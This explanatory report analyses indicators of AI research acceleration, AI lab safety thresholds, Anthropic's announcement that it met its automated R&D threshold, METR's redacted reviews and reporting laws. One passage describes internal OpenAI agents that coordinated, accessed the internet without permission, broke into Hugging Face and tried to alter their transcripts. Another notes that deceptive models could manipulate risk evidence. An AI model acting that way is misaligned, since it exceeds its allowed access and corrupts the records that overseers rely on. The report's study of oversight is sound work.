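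Once a gap appears, analysts still have to work out whether it reflects a one-off jump or a faster pace. A single exceptional model that scores five points above trend looks much like a doubling of the pace that began about four months earlier. Analysts can tell which it was from the next models, because the gap stays at five points after a one-off jump but keeps growing by 3.5 points every three months if the pace has doubled.

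Even a lasting change in slope isn't enough to tell us what caused it. Reinforcement learning can make improvements easier to find without AI doing more of the research, as Davidson argues about recent progress.

### Revenue and compute prices

Todd likes revenue as an indicator because it is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep up that pace after overtaking OpenAI.

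Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. But revenue was only 47% higher than in the previous quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 4.7 over a year. The slowdown is weak evidence about research. In the same months, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast.

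Compute prices could rise sooner. If AI could do the work of skilled employees, companies would bid for the chips to run it. Todd estimates that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten workers at GPT-5's level. If each did work worth $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 of work an hour, so its rental price could rise far above $2.

Chip rental prices had historically fallen about 30% a year, but they rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, which put them about 46% above the old trend. A chip shortage or a popular coding tool could raise prices this way without a takeoff. Rental prices may also not reflect demand from labs that own their chips or have long contracts.

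### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked across the whole economy for signs of a singularity, which he defined as rapid improvements in computing pushing economic growth higher and higher. Whether this happens depends largely on whether computers can replace other inputs, especially human labour, or only work alongside them.

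Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else is 2, companies use four times as much computing relative to other inputs, and spending on computing doubles relative to spending on everything else. The fastest-improving part of the economy then takes up a growing share of it, which raises overall growth. If the elasticity is 0.5, companies use only 1.4 times as much computing relative to other inputs, and relative spending on it falls by 29%. Computing's share of the economy then shrinks, and the slower-improving parts hold back overall growth.

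The economist William Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was approaching by looking for accelerating productivity, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock, among other signs. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data came from before today's language models, but the tests remain useful because they measure changes in the economy, which high benchmark scores don't guarantee.

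The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity shows no sign of a takeoff.

Labour's share of income looks more like Nordhaus's scenario. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). This year is on track to be the first in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. But the share had already been falling for decades, so AI can't be the only cause of the decline.

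Both figures would lag behind a takeoff in AI research, perhaps by years. AI labs employ a tiny fraction of American workers, so even a tenfold rise in their productivity would hardly affect the national average. Other companies would have to adopt the new models and reorganise their work, and they would pay for this before seeing most of the benefits. Government statistics also take weeks or months to appear, and agencies often revise them.

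### Interest rates

Financial markets could give an earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that an expected takeoff should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow more when investment pays well. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. A standard approximation covers both cases:

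real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ (theta) is how strongly they want to even out spending over time. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, expected growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. It would be 11% if everyone expected 10% growth, or 6% if they expected 2% growth and a 3% yearly risk of extinction.

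Interest rates work as an indicator for both good and bad takeoffs, but they reflect what investors believe. Investors may not have thought about a takeoff, or may expect it too late to affect today's bonds. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. Rates can also rise because governments borrow heavily or companies build data centres, whether or not those data centres lead to a takeoff.

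### How Todd and Clark combine the signals

Some writers combine several indicators because each one can mislead. Todd looked for a break in the trend and then asked whether AI was helping researchers enough to have caused it. Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, or three times the usual pace. But Todd thought AI was making researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up overall progress to about 1.2 times its usual pace. That was too little to account for the jump, so he thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely than a feedback loop.

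This check is useful because it can rule out an explanation even when the index really has sped up, but it depends heavily on the uplift estimate. If researchers had actually become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the explanation would have been much harder to dismiss, though Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace.

Todd said he would watch Mythos's 80% time horizon, the next releases on the ECI, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of uplift, and compute prices. Since then, Fable 5.2 has scored above the ECI trend and METR has credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration, though the company's revenue growth has slowed. By his standards, the case for an acceleration is now stronger, mainly because the new evidence covers both the pace of progress and its cause.

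Clark asked whether AI could do each part of building AI. He collected results on many benchmarks and gave more weight to the overall pattern than to any one score.

| Benchmark | What AI has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix problems in real software | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
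| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by further training | none given | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for people |

From this and other evidence, Clark concluded that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He was less sure that AI can have radically new ideas, but he thought most progress in AI comes from scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it.

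The decisive sign for Todd would be a lasting acceleration that AI's contribution can explain, while for Clark it would be AI covering every necessary skill. Clark's approach can give an earlier warning, because AI could acquire the skills before progress speeds up. But a program can score the results on most of his benchmarks, so their rising together is less impressive than it seems. The scores would also look much the same whether full automation led to an explosion or to a modest speed-up. And a test on which AI already scores 95% has little room to show further acceleration.

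Todd's approach can distinguish those outcomes, but only after they begin to diverge. The two methods work best in sequence. In a takeoff, AI would first master research skills, then do more of a lab's work with less supervision, and finally the lab's models would improve faster without a matching increase in compute. If the last step came without the first two, the cause would more likely be a new training method discovered by people.

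### The indicators compared

The lead times below are rough judgements, counted from the moment when AI progress starts to accelerate.

| Indicator | Lead time | Main false alarm | Main missed case | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Months to years before | AI masters long tasks that a program can check, but not research judgement | AI speeds people up without finishing long tasks alone | METR, mostly for public models |
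| Trials comparing AI models | Months before | A large gain on one unusual task | Better choice of research projects | METR and other testers |
| Researcher time | Months before | A change in company priorities | Thinking away from the screen | Labs |
| Capital share of research spending | Around the same time | Dearer chips or a larger training run | Better AI on the same budget | Labs |
| AI's share of research work | Months before | AI does many easy tasks | AI takes over the last human task | Labs |
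| AI's permissions | Months before | A lab trusts AI too early | People approve everything AI suggests | Labs |
| Slope of a capability index | About 5 months after a sudden doubling | A one-off jump or easier benchmarks | Fast progress in unreleased models | Epoch AI for public models, labs for internal ones |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Months after | Gains that come from larger training runs | Gains that raise only the best score | Labs, with rough outside estimates |
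| Generation time | One or two generations after | More frequent but smaller updates | A better scaffold around the same model | Labs |
| Revenue | Months after | One company wins customers from another | A lab saves its best AI for research | Companies, with some public filings |
| Compute prices | Months before or after | A chip shortage | Labs use chips they already own | Cloud companies and their customers |
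| Productivity and labour share | Years after | Changes unrelated to AI | A takeoff that has not spread beyond the labs | Government statistical agencies |
| Real interest rates | Possibly years before | Heavy government borrowing | Investors don't see it coming | Anyone, from bond prices |

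## Who could tell that a threshold had been crossed?

AI companies hold most of the data that would give early warning of a takeoff, and some have written down how much acceleration would call for stronger precautions. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Hardly anyone outside the company could check the claim, partly because Anthropic relied on forecasts about models it had not yet released.

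### What the companies wrote down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the company's threshold for automated R&D. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate has to be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
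2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double the rate, it would rise 81-fold.

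OpenAI set its levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Level | What has to happen | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic | More security research, monitoring and outside review |
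| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
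| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Google's internal governance bodies | Tighter security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google's internal governance bodies | Still tighter security and a safety review |

A lab whose models improved three times as fast as before would be well past Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical. In Anthropic's example, progress at five times the earlier pace would multiply effective compute by about 59,000 in a year. OpenAI's Critical level is also the only one in the table that calls for a halt.

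### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. The company plans ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Its risk reports must cover all this work, and at least one independent expert must review them.

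Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as a whole go much further. They say developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing their models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

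That problem makes the threshold less useful as a brake. The threshold mainly leads Anthropic to watch its own research more closely and publish more about it.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

METR doubted Anthropic's evidence well before November. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 called the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted the conclusion because people had used and tested Claude Opus 4.6 since its release, and nothing suggested that the model could automate research in a key field.

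METR criticised the staff survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The policy that took effect in July covers that possibility.

The next risk report, in August, covered models as of 15 July. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

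METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. On Epoch AI's public index, which had been rising about 14 points a year, that difference would be 0.4 points after a year. Two versions of what seems to be the same Anthropic model can differ by four times as much on Anthropic's own index.

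METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, in the sense that the evidence did not rule it out. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

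Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and kept revising its prospectus. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. METR had just estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. This appears to satisfy the first two conditions.

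The argument is strong on the second condition, because Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI is responsible, but it is weaker on the first. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest run of three generations was 10% faster than that average, METR's main figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. METR's range, from 1.3 to 3, is wide enough that the first condition may or may not have been met.

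Four days later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on the performance of its current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects.

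Cotra was therefore right that the threshold was within reach, but Anthropic did not confirm that its pace had already doubled. It also did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected to go, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors learned of the decision from a securities filing, where a company can face legal liability for omitting important risks. But a company selling shares also has a reason to say its research is speeding up, so it is hard to tell whether the filing was unusually cautious or unusually optimistic.

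### Why outsiders find out late

Labs use their best models internally before anyone else can try them. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could therefore automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. By the time an analyst who follows public releases sees a model, the lab may have already used it for weeks or months to help build the next one.

AI companies may also run their models with far more compute than members of the public do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that they use 10,000 times as much. If that is right, outsiders could underestimate what a model contributes to research even after its release, because they could not afford to run it on the same scale.

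The gap between public scores and internal progress may now widen. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. But Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop developing AI. If Anthropic keeps improving its internal models during the pause, its public scores will stay flat, and an observer could mistake that for a slowdown.

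Even outsiders with special access take time to report. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which matter now that Anthropic has based its decision on such forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

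According to METR, Anthropic said it restricted disclosure to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the restrictions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might teach rivals how to speed up their research.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI sped up training could show other labs how to do the same, and spreading it might speed up the process that worries METR. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot judge how much of the missing evidence would have helped another lab. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

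Keeping information from competitors also doesn't require keeping it from everyone. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence without publishing it.

How much readers can learn from a published review depends on its terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, the public might never hear about a review that a company vetoed. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic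 had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. He thinks it should request one next time.

### Could the company itself miss it?

Anthropic has far more data than anyone outside the company, yet it has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. Much of its evidence comes from what it calls "lagging indicators". A benchmark score, for example, measures a model after the important research behind it was done months earlier, so by the time several scores establish a trend, the faster research is well under way.

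This is a good reason to let expectations count towards the threshold. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, and easier for the company to adjust in its own favour. Anthropic could reduce that problem by recording its forecasts with an outside body before the models exist, so that somebody could later compare them with the results.

Automation could make it harder for an AI company to see what is happening in its own work. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work, until no person or group can easily understand and control them. People who no longer write the code or run the experiments may also lose the skill to notice when something is wrong.

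AI systems might tamper with the evidence. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the transcripts of what they had done. A lab that measures its acceleration from logs kept by AI agents needs to make sure the agents can't change those logs.

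In its policy, Anthropic recommends treating key evidence as suspect once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, because a deceptive model might have manipulated it. AI already has a small part in the process. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace one by someone independent of both Claude and Anthropic.

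### Proposals for seeing inside the labs

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report a standard set of indicators to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much research AI does, how fast models improve and what limits further progress. They would also describe how a company decides to give AI a bigger role, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

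Standard definitions would have helped in August. If a regulator had specified the indicator and baseline in advance, Anthropic would have had to report 1.97, with its margin of error, and could not have chosen between "less than 2" and "roughly 2". Companies could also share details that they now redact from public documents if they reported to auditors bound by confidentiality.

A company chooses what goes into its report, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal use, or place auditors inside certain companies. They point to American nuclear plants and banks, where government inspectors already supervise private companies. The strictest rules would apply to companies at the frontier of automated research, or to those whose AI passes some level of research ability.

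Such powers carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Inspectors with access to a lab's methods would also become targets for spies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and earlier in the autumn Amodei called for them to have employee-like access. He writes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

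An evaluator with that kind of access could see a new model in use on its first day, which would remove most of the delay. But early knowledge helps the public only if the evaluator can share it with someone who has the power to act. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also end the access when it becomes inconvenient.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) comes closest to covering internal use. Large AI developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could matter a great deal if only insiders can see the evidence.

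However, a company can comply without ever stating how much AI has sped up its research. The law concerns risks of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a doubled pace of research is not such a risk. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so only officials see them.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model may leave another gap, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A lab that learns to use compute more efficiently could therefore build a very capable research model without having to include it in its reports on internal use.

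New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that companies keep in-house. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators to report.

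Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how closely they would watch what happens inside a lab:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.
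- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A lab could already have used the model in its own research for months by then.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the proposals by Amodei and by Chan and colleagues, and it is the only one of the three that would put officials where they could watch a model's internal use directly. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their old pace, they would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years.
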